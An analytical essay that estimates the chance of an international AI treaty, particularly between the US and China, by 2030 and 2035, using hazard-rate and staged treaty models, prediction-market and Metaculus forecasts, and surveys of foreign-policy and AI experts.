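T is the time until the event, in years from now, and exp(−λt) is the chance that it has still not happened after t years. If each year is divided into n short intervals, each with a λ/n chance of the event, the chance of getting through t years without it is (1 − λ/n)^(nt), which approaches exp(−λt) as the intervals get shorter. The same formula converts a probability on a forecasting platform into a hazard rate.

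The event has a 50% chance of happening by the median duration, so λ is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the median. A median of 12 years gives λ = 0.058. Counting from the end of 2026, this implies a 21% chance that an AI treaty is in force by the end of 2030 and a 41% chance by the end of 2035.

Those figures are too high, because all six treaties behind the 12-year median eventually entered into force. If only half of serious proposals ever get that far, which is a guess, the estimates fall to about 10% and 20%.

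A constant hazard rate also gives an AI treaty nearly the same chance of entering into force in January 2027 as in January 2030, even though talks must come first and no government has opened any. Real delays don't fit a constant rate either. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) collected 4,467 ratification dates for 51 environmental treaties and found the delays roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which peaks fairly early and has a long tail of very slow cases. The median delay among states that ratified was 328 days for the Paris Agreement and 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for a convention on shared rivers.

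### A model with stages

A better model adds up the stages that a treaty has to go through:

T = W + N + R

W is the wait until formal talks begin, N is the length of the talks up to signature, and R is the time from signature to entry into force. The probability of a treaty by a given date is the chance that the talks succeed and that W + N + R is no longer than the time left until that date.

Two forecasts from 2023 used stages like these. Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, considered a hypothetical US-Chinese agreement to regulate training runs. Guest estimated that getting from widespread alarm about extreme AI risks to a signed agreement would take about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. This estimate assumed that the alarm led both governments to negotiate seriously, which Guest thought about 40% likely even if people worried about long-term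 risks pushed hard for negotiations.

*How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* (2023), a report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, added a stage before the negotiations and another after them. Its author gave a 60% chance that policymakers would become alarmed enough by 2026, used Guest's four years for the negotiations, and allowed another six to twelve months to put oversight into practice. The report concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of finishing before the agreement stopped being useful. That figure is the chance of having enough time for an agreement, which is different from the chance of reaching one.

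Here is a worked example for a binding US-Chinese agreement, which other states could also join. All the inputs are illustrative:

- Formal talks on limiting frontier AI begin at a constant rate of 0.15 a year, which is about a 14% chance each year.
- Half of all talks eventually produce a signed agreement.
- Successful talks take one, four or eleven years, with equal probability. These are roughly the averages of the two fastest, two middle and two slowest finished treaties in the table.
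- Entry into force comes two years after signature.

For a treaty to be signed by the end of 2030, one-year talks would have to begin by the end of 2029, three years after the starting date. The chance that talks begin by then is 1 − exp(−0.15 × 3), or 36%. Four-year talks would have to begin immediately and eleven-year talks would finish too late, so neither adds to the estimate. Only a third of successful talks take one year, which reduces the 36% to 12%. Half of all talks fail, so the chance of signature by the end of 2030 is 6%.

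Extending the deadline to the end of 2035 gives talks more time. One-year talks would finish by then if they began within the first eight years (a 70% chance), and four-year talks if they began within the first five (53%). Eleven-year talks would still finish too late. Averaging 70%, 53% and zero gives 41%, and halving this to account for talks that fail gives about 20%.

Entry into force takes two more years, so the talks would have to begin two years earlier. That lowers the probabilities to 2% by the end of 2030 and 16% by the end of 2035. But governments might follow an agreement before it enters into force. Guest thought it 70% likely that a signed agreement would be in force, or mostly followed informally, within six months. With a six-month delay, the probabilities would be 5% and 19%.

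Changing the inputs moves the results as follows:

| Inputs | Signed by end of 2030 | Signed by end of 2035 | In force by end of 2030 | In force by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 6% | 20% | 2% | 16% |
| Talks begin at twice the rate | 10% | 28% | 4% | 24% |
| Only a quarter of talks succeed | 3% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| All successful talks take one year, and signature brings the agreement into force | 18% | 35% | 18% | 35% |

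The constant hazard rate gives a 10% chance of a treaty in force by the end of 2030, even after allowing for failed proposals, while the staged model gives 2%. The gap is much smaller by the end of 2035, because by then there has been time for all the stages. A forecaster who skips the stages will therefore overestimate the chance of a treaty, especially in the next few years.

### Failed talks leave no treaty

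Lists of treaties leave out the negotiations that produced nothing, so they make treaty-making look faster and more reliable than it is. Korula included only treaties adopted after 1972 and in force by 1992, so a treaty from 1989 could qualify only if it entered into force within three years. Her sample omits the Law of the Sea convention, adopted in 1982, because it had still not entered into force. KEI's averages have the same problem, since they exclude four of the listed treaties that were not yet in force and so had no duration to count.

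Neither sample includes talks that never produced a text. For example, the General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, but negotiations have never properly started, so no average of treaty durations includes those 33 years.

An easy way to correct part of the bias is to count unfinished talks for the time they have already taken, as the table of eight treaties does. Including the unfinished pandemic and plastics talks raises the median from about four years to about five. Only three of the eight treaties opened for signature within four years of the start of talks.

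The share of talks that fail is harder to estimate. Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements between countries happen, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. The 50% success rate in the example is therefore a guess, and changing it to 25% halves every result.

A failed negotiation can also lead to a later success. At the second UN conference on the law of the sea, in 1960, a proposal on territorial waters and fishing zones fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority, and the conference ended without agreement on either. That failure led to the third conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982 and produced a convention (The Commonwealth's *BBNJ Agreement briefing note 3* (2026)). The staged model treats a breakdown as final, which makes its estimate for 2035 slightly too pessimistic. This assumption matters very little for 2030,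 because there would hardly be time for a second attempt.

### Which treaties to compare

Another forecaster could choose eight different treaties and get a different answer. Guest dealt with this by averaging five groups of past agreements, with these weights:

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
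| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Agreements among three or more states since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those of the post-1945 agreements that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, or 3.3 without the inspection agreements. There is a case for leaving them out, because their 9.4 years run from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its inspection agreement took effect, which is not the length of a negotiation. But of all the groups, they show most directly how long states take to accept inspectors.

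Treaties in the broad post-1945 group took 2.9 years on average from first written proposal to signature. The six finished treaties in the first table took a median of more than nine years to go through roughly the same stages. Those six are famous treaties on difficult subjects, while a broad sample also contains many routine ones. A limit on frontier AI seems closer to the difficult treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START, which took nine years, perhaps the closest precedent.

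A forecast has to use the whole spread of durations rather than any average, because almost all the chance of an early agreement comes from unusually quick talks. Assuming that every negotiation takes exactly 4.5 years would put the chance of signature by the end of 2030 at zero, even though two of the six finished treaties took less than a year.

### Deals between two governments

The United States and China could agree much faster than 100 countries could. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* focuses on these two, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that some proposers thought bilateral treaties were more feasible in the shorter term. Others thought any treaty would be infeasible in the short to medium term and preferred to coordinate existing initiatives.

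Some international agreements have been concluded very quickly. American and Soviet officials began talks on preventing incidents between their warships in October 1971. The two countries signed an agreement the following May, and it took effect the same day. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty, took about a year to negotiate and entered into force ten months after signature. If a US president could make an AI deal by executive agreement, it might not need ratification.

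However, the quick deals either demanded little or reused earlier work. The agreement on naval incidents did not require either country to give up any ships. New START's negotiators could draw on about 15 years of inspections under the original START. That earlier treaty took "nine years of intermittent negotiation", according to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The final Moscow talks on the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 lasted less than two weeks, but the governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958.

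A US-Chinese agreement to share information about AI incidents could therefore move as quickly as the naval deal did. A cap on training would be the first of its kind, with no existing inspection system to build on, and a president would probably have trouble avoiding a Senate vote on it. The last row of the staged model's results, 18% by the end of 2030 and 35% by the end of 2035, is best read as an upper estimate for a cap, because it assumes that every successful negotiation is as quick as the quickest in the table.

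### How AI could differ

AI develops much faster than missiles or plastics did, which could speed up diplomacy. Guest expected frightened leaders to negotiate more urgently than their predecessors, but lowered the estimate only from 4.5 years to four. The adjustment was small partly because leaders might stall to keep their options open while they learned which safety measures worked. The Bristol report would have estimated one to two years, but deferred to Guest's more extensive research.

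Fast progress could also slow the talks. Negotiators who spend four years on a text may find that it regulates systems nobody builds any more, and a country that expects to be ahead next year has a reason to wait.

Checking compliance would also be difficult. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty to halt AI development and acknowledges that it would be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Guest thought complex verification would be the most likely cause of a long delay between signing and implementation if the two sides didn't trust each other enough to start without it. Governments could prepare by developing ways to monitor computing power before any talks begin.

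The staged model can include both urgency and verification. Suppose that urgency lets half of successful talks finish in one year, with the rest split equally between four and eleven years, but that verification problems cut the success rate from 50% to 40%. The chance of signature is then 7% by the end of 2030 and 19% by the end of 2035, almost the same as before.

The stages may also depend on each other, though the model treats them as independent. An event that frightened both governments into opening talks would probably make those talks shorter and more likely to succeed. The 6% for 2030 is therefore an average of two situations. There is a small chance of a crisis, in which case an agreement could come within a year or two, and a much larger chance of no such crisis, in which case a treaty by then is very unlikely.

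## What forecasting platforms and prediction markets say

Forecasters on public platforms think an AI treaty is much more likely than the history of treaties suggests. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users gave a 26% chance that the United States and China would sign one before 2030. The basic staged model gives about 4% for the same deadline. The forecasters may know something that a base rate leaves out, but there were only 26 of them, and their numbers are hard to reconcile with forecasts on other questions.

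### The two Metaculus treaty questions

Metaculus has one question about whether both countries will sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and another about whether both will be parties to one. In January 2025, 19 forecasters on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* put the chance of signature at 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040. The figures were almost the same a month earlier. By autumn they were much lower, according to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that lists current forecasts on several AI questions.

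Forecasts of being party to a treaty have always been lower. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* stood at 20% for 2030 in October 2024, 19% in July 2025, and 16% in October 2025, with 22 forecasters.

| Question | Date of reading | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both countries sign | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
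| Both countries sign | Autumn 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |

The deadlines fall on January 1, so "before 2030" is a year earlier than "by the end of 2030", the deadline used for the base rates.

In January 2025, the forecasters gave a 50% chance that a treaty would be signed by around the end of 2032. By autumn, that date had moved to the start of 2040. The Trump administration, which took office that January, opposed global AI rules, and that could justify some of the seven-year shift. But at least seven new people had also joined a group of 19, and that alone could easily have moved the result.

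Part of any such fall is due to the passage of time, because a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance has to lower the probability as the deadline gets closer. If a treaty had a 20% chance over the five and a quarter years from October 2024, it would have a 16% or 17% chance a year later if nothing had happened. The party forecast for 2030 was 16% by then, so the passage of time explains almost all of its fall. The same adjustment would take the signature forecast from 35% to about 31%. The rest of its drop, to 26%, reflects people changing their minds or different people answering.

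### Why the yearly chance would fall after 2030

The October 2025 forecasts of 16% by January 2030 and 25% by January 2035 imply a lower annual chance of a treaty after January 2030. The hazard rate (the annual rate given that no treaty exists yet) is −ln(0.84)/4.2, or about 4%, for the 4.2 years to January 2030. For the next five years it is −ln(0.75/0.84)/5, or about 2%. If the rate had stayed the same, the 2035 forecast would have been 32%.

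The earlier readings on the same question also show a fall after 2030, from over 4% a year to under 3%. On the signature question, the autumn 2025 figures fall from about 7% to 4%. The pattern therefore appears in more than one reading, but these aren't independent confirmations, because many of the same people probably answered each time.

It could be justified if the opportunity for a deal is shrinking. A few companies in two countries build most of the leading models today, so a deal between those two governments could cover them. If many more countries can train such models in the 2030s, the United States and China would gain less from a bilateral treaty. Forecasters might also expect the most frightening AI developments to come before 2030, and think that if those don't persuade governments to act, later ones won't either.

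The yearly chance can also fall without anything in the world changing, because forecasters don't know whether both governments are open to a treaty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they are, and that a treaty then has about a 17% chance of arriving each year but otherwise never arrives. This gives a 16% chance by 2030 and 24% by 2035, almost exactly the Metaculus numbers. If 2030 arrives without a treaty, the chance that the governments were never open to one rises from 70% to 83%, so the forecast for the following years has to fall. This seems the best of the explanations because it doesn't require anyone to know when a crisis will come.

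In the staged model, however, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises. The next table compares the two approaches, with the Metaculus forecasts moved forward to December 2026, assuming the yearly chances haven't changed.

| Forecast | Before 2030 | Before 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: both countries sign | 19% | 35% |
| Staged model: signed | 4% | 18% |
| Metaculus: both are parties | 12% | 21% |
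| Staged model: in force | 0% | 13% |
| Staged model: one-year talks, binding on signature | 13% | 33% |

The party forecast for 2030 is close to the upper estimate for a cap on training (the last row). The forecast is incompatible with the basic version, in which even talks that began tomorrow would produce a treaty too late.

The Metaculus questions also require less than a cap, since a treaty that only monitors AI development would count. A US-Chinese agreement to report large training runs might take a year to negotiate. If forecasters have this kind of agreement in mind, 12% is high but defensible, but it would be wrong to quote it as the chance of a limit on frontier AI.

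### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

Forecasters give the US a higher probability of signing an agreement than of being a party to one, as they should. In autumn 2025, the forecast probability of being a party was a little over 60% of the probability of signing, for both 2030 and 2035. Because the Senate must approve treaties before the US can ratify them, it is reasonable to expect that many treaties a president signs will not bind the country for years, if ever.

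The ratio looks less reasonable after accounting for the delay between signature and entry into force. In the staged model, that delay is two years, so for both countries to be parties by 2030, they would have to sign by the start of 2028. The signature forecast implies about a 15% chance of that. The party forecast is 16%, which allows no chance of a signed treaty stalling in the Senate.

The same calculation for 2035 gives a 35% chance that a treaty is signed by the start of 2033, compared with a party forecast of 25%. For both figures to be right, a treaty signed by then would need about a 70% chance of being in force two years later. Together, the forecasts imply that an early treaty would enter into force more easily than a late one. That could be true of a deal made in a hurry by executive agreement. More likely, different people answered the two questions and nobody checked the answers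 against each other.

### A strict moratorium at the same price as any treaty

Manifold's moratorium market has a much stricter standard than either Metaculus question. In March 2026 the market, which had nine traders, showed a 23% chance of a moratorium by the end of 2033. The Metaculus party forecast from October 2025 also comes to 23% by that date, if the yearly chance between 2030 and 2035 stays constant.

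Both numbers could be right in principle, because a moratorium can count on Manifold without a treaty or without China. But if one in three US-Chinese AI treaties amounted to a full moratorium, which seems generous, treaties would account for only about 8 of the 23 percentage points. The other 15 would have to come from a halt without any such treaty, including one in which the United States and its allies threaten to shut down Chinese training runs. It is hard to believe that a halt without a treaty is nearly twice as likely as a moratorium by treaty, so the Manifold price is probably too high.

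Another Manifold market has the same problem over a shorter period. In March 2026, ten traders on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave a 6% chance that by the end of the year the United States and China would sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. That 6% covers less than ten months, so it is equivalent to more than 7% a year. If that rate lasted until the end of 2033, the chance would be about 45%, roughly double the moratorium market's price. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the two governments have not opened talks on any such restriction.

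Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) is about whether governments will establish a body to oversee the most powerful AI systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In February 2025, its 69 forecasters gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2030, with the middle half of forecasts ranging from 20% to 65%.

A second question asks only whether there will be a new international organisation focused on AI safety before 2029, with at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Metaculus showed it at 40% in October 2025, alongside RyanBeck's *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (2023). Extending that forecast by a year at the same rate gives 49%, almost the same as the 50% for the agency. The two forecasts are consistent only if practically every new AI safety organisation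 would be a regulator like the IAEA. A research body or a forum for exchanging test results would be far easier to create, so the 50% looks too high, or at least out of date.

On Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), 48 forecasters in October 2025 gave a 5% chance that the country would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. At about the same time, 26 forecasters gave a 26% chance that it would sign an AI treaty with China before 2030. These forecasts don't strictly conflict, because the weapons ban is a specific proposal, while any treaty that monitors AI development would satisfy the other question. But the forecasters who considered a specific treaty were much more pessimistic about the US signing than those who could imagine the terms themselves.

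### Real-money markets and professional forecasters

There seems to be no real-money market on an international AI treaty. The two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have contracts on related subjects instead. One Kalshi contract is on whether a leading AI company will pause research for safety reasons before 2027, which could happen without any agreement between governments. The outcome is determined using The New York Times as the source. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* points out that this makes the contract in effect a bet on what the newspaper will publish. One trader objected that companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns. Trading volume had reached about $27,000 by February 2026, more than a year after trading opened.

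Another Kalshi contract, available through Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* page, is about American law. A new law could make a treaty easier to implement, but Congress can regulate AI without consulting other countries.

Professional forecasters haven't filled the gap either. Good Judgment, a forecasting company known for its superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in scored tournaments), posted a question on its public site about when the United States and China would next reach an agreement on trade (Good Judgment Open, 2025). A joint statement was enough to count, and the question opened on May 30 and closed with an outcome dated June 11. Such a question is useful for scoring people quickly, but it has little to do with a treaty that might take ten years.

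The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by an American research institute, includes US AI legislation and chip export controls in its *Forecasted Questions*. In December 2025, its forecasters put the chance of a substantive federal AI law by the end of that year at 1%. Metaculus also had its paid Pro Forecasters work with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, on four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed partly in how far countries cooperate, but the exercise was designed to find useful actions rather than to predict when an agreement would arrive.

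The lack of a real-money market matters less than it might seem. A contract on a treaty before 2035 would tie up traders' money for eight years, so its price would probably overstate the chance of a treaty. Real money would help much more with questions that resolve in months, such as whether officials will publish a list of AI incidents they must report to each other.

### What weakens the numbers

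The most obvious weakness is that few people take part. With 22 forecasters, a handful of newcomers can move the median by several points. Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* had only 11 forecasters and tied the chance of a treaty to the fate of TikTok.

Manifold can show a probability for a question that nobody has bet on. In May 2026, its question about a shared US-Chinese safety benchmark stood at 25% with zero traders, so the 25% could only be a starting value. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions wrote the question. The system's explanation, shown below the question, gives a probability of 7%, on the grounds that official talks exist but shared technical standards are much rarer than general statements.

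Metaculus forecasts can also be out of date, because a prediction can keep counting toward the aggregate long after the forecaster has stopped following the subject. The question on an IAEA-like agency opened in October 2023, weeks before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, when several leaders were praising the idea of a global AI regulator. Its 50% forecast may partly reflect optimism from that time.

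Play money is another problem. Manifold's traders bet with a currency called mana and lose only status when they are wrong. Metaculus doesn't use real money either, but it scores every forecast. Both sites had a question, with the same rules, on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in large training runs before 2026. In May 2025, 57 traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* put the probability at 12%. A month later, 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) put it at 2.5%, with the middle half between 1% and 5%. Very little of that gap is due to the month between the two forecasts.

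Manifold's odds were about five times as high. If its moratorium market were off by the same factor, 23% would become about 5%. A single pair of questions isn't enough to justify a general correction, but it does suggest that 23% is too high.

The long wait for a payout also gives traders little reason to correct the moratorium price. In March 2026, a bet against a moratorium cost 77 mana and would pay 100 at the end of 2033, a return of about 3.4% a year. Traders can earn that much in an afternoon on a short-term question, such as one about next week's model release.

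Enthusiasts also write many of these questions, and often trade them. One user's entire comment on the moratorium market was "I hope so..." The question about a 2026 agreement on frontier research came from a user who asked for an option about "some international slow down" or a "proper solution to prevent human extinction". The AI program that runs the market accepted the proposal and wrote the rules. When another user asked for more precision, the program wrote an explanation that required at least two of eight major powers to sign, but a new headline that required the United States and China. An agreement between France and Germany would satisfy the explanation but not the headline.

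Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* is also based on a campaign's proposal, a draft treaty called TAISC. The treaty would create a joint AI safety laboratory and an international commission, and ban large training runs outside the laboratory's remit. The market's creator accepts any treaty with those three features, whatever its name. The market resolves yes if at least one country ratifies such a treaty by the end of 2030, even if the treaty isn't in force. That country could be a small state with no large data centres, so even a high price would be almost no evidence about whether the United States or China will accept limits.

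The forecasters' record doesn't show how much to trust them. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that the two countries would be parties to an AI treaty by January 1, 2025, and scored close to the maximum when no treaty appeared. But the question had opened only ten months earlier, and nobody who followed the news expected a treaty that fast.

### Price movements around the 2026 summits

The clearest price movement was on Polymarket, in a contract on whether the Trump administration would announce a US-Chinese AI safety channel or a dialogue on AI risk by May 22. When Trump left for Beijing on May 13, Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* showed a 47% chance, but on only $151 of trading. A Struct trade list from that day recorded just seven traders. The price of a "yes" fell from 65 to 38 cents in about three hours, mostly in a single trade of 20 contracts.

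On May 14, Bessent announced plans for talks with China on AI guardrails, Semafor reported. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The price on Polymarket was only 7% on May 17, with almost $9,000 traded by then, and 8% the next day, although the announcements had looked like very good news for anyone holding "yes".

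The likely reason is that the contract's rules excluded negotiations and expressions of openness and relied mainly on official American information. Bessent had described plans, and the firmer announcement came from Beijing. Traders seem to have been betting on whether these statements were "definitive" enough.

On May 24, two days after the deadline, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a page that tracks Polymarket prices, showed the contract at 100 cents, up about 94 cents in a day. No new summit had occurred, so the jump probably reflects a decision about how to apply the rules. An error is also possible, since a contract on halting arms sales to Taiwan rose to 100 cents the same day, and Orrery flagged one of the seven contracts in the group as disputed or awaiting settlement. In either case, the price had been below 10 cents for days while a dialogue was already under public discussion, so it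 was a poor measure of what the two governments were doing.

The September summit would have been a clearer test because, as Stan reported, both governments published the results. But the Polymarket contract that drew attention beforehand was about Taiwan. Francis (2026), in *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%*, reported a price near 2% for an American endorsement on that subject.

In July 2026, after the Beijing summit, the forecast on Metaculus' longer-term question, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, was 35%, down from 40%. The number of forecasters had grown from 44 to 86. The shorter time left before the deadline would alone have lowered the forecast to about 32%, so the summit may have helped a little, or the new forecasters may have been more optimistic. The reasons listed on the page include American opposition to AI safety agreements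 and the possibility that disasters will force countries to cooperate. Oddly, the page lists US opposition to international oversight as a factor that makes a new organisation more likely.

The treaty forecasts from autumn 2025 predate all three summits, so they can't show the summits' effect, but they do give a baseline for judging newer forecasts. If only the date had changed, the party question would now stand at about 12% for 2030 and 21% for 2035. If the live numbers are close to those, the summits made no difference to the forecasters. If the 2030 figure is still 16%, the forecasters have become more optimistic, because less time remains before the deadline.

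## What surveys of experts say

Foreign policy experts mostly expect countries to have competing AI rules in 2035. This seems to make a treaty less likely, but it can't be converted into a probability. Most expert surveys on the subject have the same problem, because they record how experts picture the future, what would change their minds, or what they want governments to do. Only a few collect numerical forecasts that can later be scored.

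### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organisation and research institute, ran its survey from April 30 to June 16, 2026. It emailed its members and those of the Council of Councils, a global network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal reported 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. A third of respondents answered only the first two sections and did not reach the policy questions, including those about a treaty.

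About 230 respondents answered questions about their backgrounds. Of these, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Nearly three quarters rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, while 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology that highly.

CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* asked how coherent or fragmented international AI governance would be by 2035. Respondents answered on a slider that ranged from each major country having its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement mechanisms. More than 80% chose the fragmented half, and the median score was 29, where 100 means full coherence.

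A score of 29 could come from someone sure that countries would share a few weak rules or from someone torn between a strong treaty and no rules at all, so it doesn't mean a 29% chance of common rules. The slider also covers much more than a treaty on frontier AI. For example, the United States and China could cap training runs while the rest of the world still disagreed about privacy, copyright and liability.

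Another slider asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI. CFR combined the two scales into four possible futures:

| | Fragmented governance | Coherent governance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three actors can build frontier AI | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
| Dozens of actors can build it | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

A US-Chinese treaty limiting frontier AI would fit best under Regulated Bipolarity, one of the survey's four futures. Respondents ranked the futures by how much each would stabilise or destabilise the world, but were not asked which was most likely. Their slider responses partly answer that question, since fewer than 20% of respondents can have placed the world in either of the coherent futures.

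### What CFR asked about a treaty

CFR asked directly how likely it is that a multilateral treaty will be in force by 2035 with binding obligations on the development or deployment of frontier AI and some verification or enforcement beyond voluntary reporting. The question is stricter than the Metaculus questions, which don't require verification, but it doesn't require the United States or China to take part.

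Respondents chose one of five answers, ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The text of the published results doesn't include their answers. Even a full breakdown would be hard to use, because "unlikely" might mean 3% to one person and 30% to another.

Respondents were next asked what would have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. They most often chose a US-China bilateral agreement, ahead of options such as the European Union, a UN-led process, and the United States with its close partners. This is a reason to watch Washington and Beijing more closely than the UN. It is not a reason to raise the estimated chance of a framework, because even respondents who put that chance at 1% had to choose an option. In a separate summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal called a US-China deal "a dim prospect", which is their own judgement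 and not a survey result.

The survey opened two weeks before the Beijing summit and closed three months before the two governments announced their incident channel. Some respondents answered before any talk of a new dialogue, and none knew what it would lead to.

### Effects are not probabilities

CFR also listed seven events and asked how much each would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within the next three years. These are the results for governance that bear most on an agreement:

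| Event | Effect on governance, by share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Binding international treaty or framework | Over 70%: more coherent |
| Serious AI accident or security incident | Over 70%: more coherent; 9%: minimal effect |
| Large protests against AI | 44%: more coherent; 35%: minimal effect |
| Military conflict or acute crisis between the US and China | 53%: more fragmented |

The first result is close to true by definition, so it is surprising that more people didn't agree. Perhaps some were thinking of a treaty like the Council of Europe's, which would not affect most frontier AI.

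The last item combines a war between the United States and China, which would probably end any talks, with an acute crisis, which might start them. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a ban on most nuclear tests. Readers can't tell from the 53% which event respondents had in mind.

Respondents rated the effect a serious AI accident would have if one happened. They didn't estimate how likely an accident was or choose between triggers, so CFR misreads the result when it says in its own summary that more than 70% of them consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change".

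As a made-up example, suppose a serious accident has a 20% chance of happening within three years and would triple the chance of a treaty, from 4% to 12%. The accident would be the most powerful trigger on the list, but the overall chance of a treaty would still be only 5.6%. Cases with no accident would account for 3.2 of those percentage points, so if a treaty came, it would more likely than not have come without an accident.

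### What the AI Pathways workshop forecast

About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts spent two days estimating probabilities at the AI Pathways workshop, which Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in spring 2023. Five or six of them answered each question. According to Metaculus, their median forecast was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs.

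If the deadline was the start of 2030, that is about 2.6% a year. At the same yearly rate, the chance from December 2026 would be about 8%, which is twice the staged model's 4% for signature but less than half of the 19% implied by the public Metaculus forecasts. Some of the difference from the public forecasts makes sense, because the workshop asked about one particular kind of treaty. The rest could easily be chance, because the median of a five-person group is one person's answer.

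The workshop was also pessimistic about meaningful US policy, by which it meant policy that reduces existential risk by more than a trivial amount. Participants gave these chances:

| US policy | Deadline | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| Limits on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Limits on software access to models, to prevent self-improvement | 2027 | 7% |
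| Firmware that tracks how chips are used | 2028 | 7% |

These probabilities can't be added up, since one law could include several of the policies. The chance of getting at least one of the two policies with a 2027 deadline is between 15% and 22%.

The 15% forecast for reporting looks too low in hindsight. In October 2023, about six months after the workshop, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a national rule can also disappear quickly. The missed forecast suggests that governments can adopt modest measures faster than a careful group expects, though a single miss at 15% doesn't discredit a forecaster.

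Unlike CFR, the workshop quantified the effect of an accident. Participants put the chance that the US would limit training computation by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. They thought such a catastrophe was 80% likely by 2030. However, a disaster met their definition if it led a senior official from one of five major powers to express concern publicly, so many events could qualify without persuading anyone to negotiate.

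### What the LEAP panel expects governments to do

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger source of probabilities, a panel known as LEAP whose 339 experts make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and also puts questions to superforecasters and the general public.

The panel turned to major risks in May and June 2026, after covering security and geopolitics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) highlights no results about a treaty. One highlighted result is about a government limit on AI, and another helps with the question of how likely a serious accident is, which CFR left open.

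| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% | – |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| The same harm by 2035 (implied) | 31% | 35% | – |

The last row is based on another answer, in which both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, happens by 2035.

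The release restriction requires much less than an international agreement, since one government could meet it by blocking one model. If the median expert gives even that about a 50% chance by 2030, the probability of a binding US-Chinese limit on training by then should be far lower.

A national limit on AI can also be a sign that an international agreement is less likely. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count for the survey question because both models had already been released. It restricted frontier AI by keeping the technology from other countries, and China is very unlikely to have seen that as an invitation to negotiate.

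Panelists who expected a restriction after 2030 argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. The same argument applies to a treaty, because governments will feel less pressure to sign one if companies hold back their most dangerous models on their own.

### How LEAP reported a vote share as a probability

LEAP's questions are more precise than those in most surveys, but the institute misreported one of its best-known results. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one best matched reality. On average, they predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

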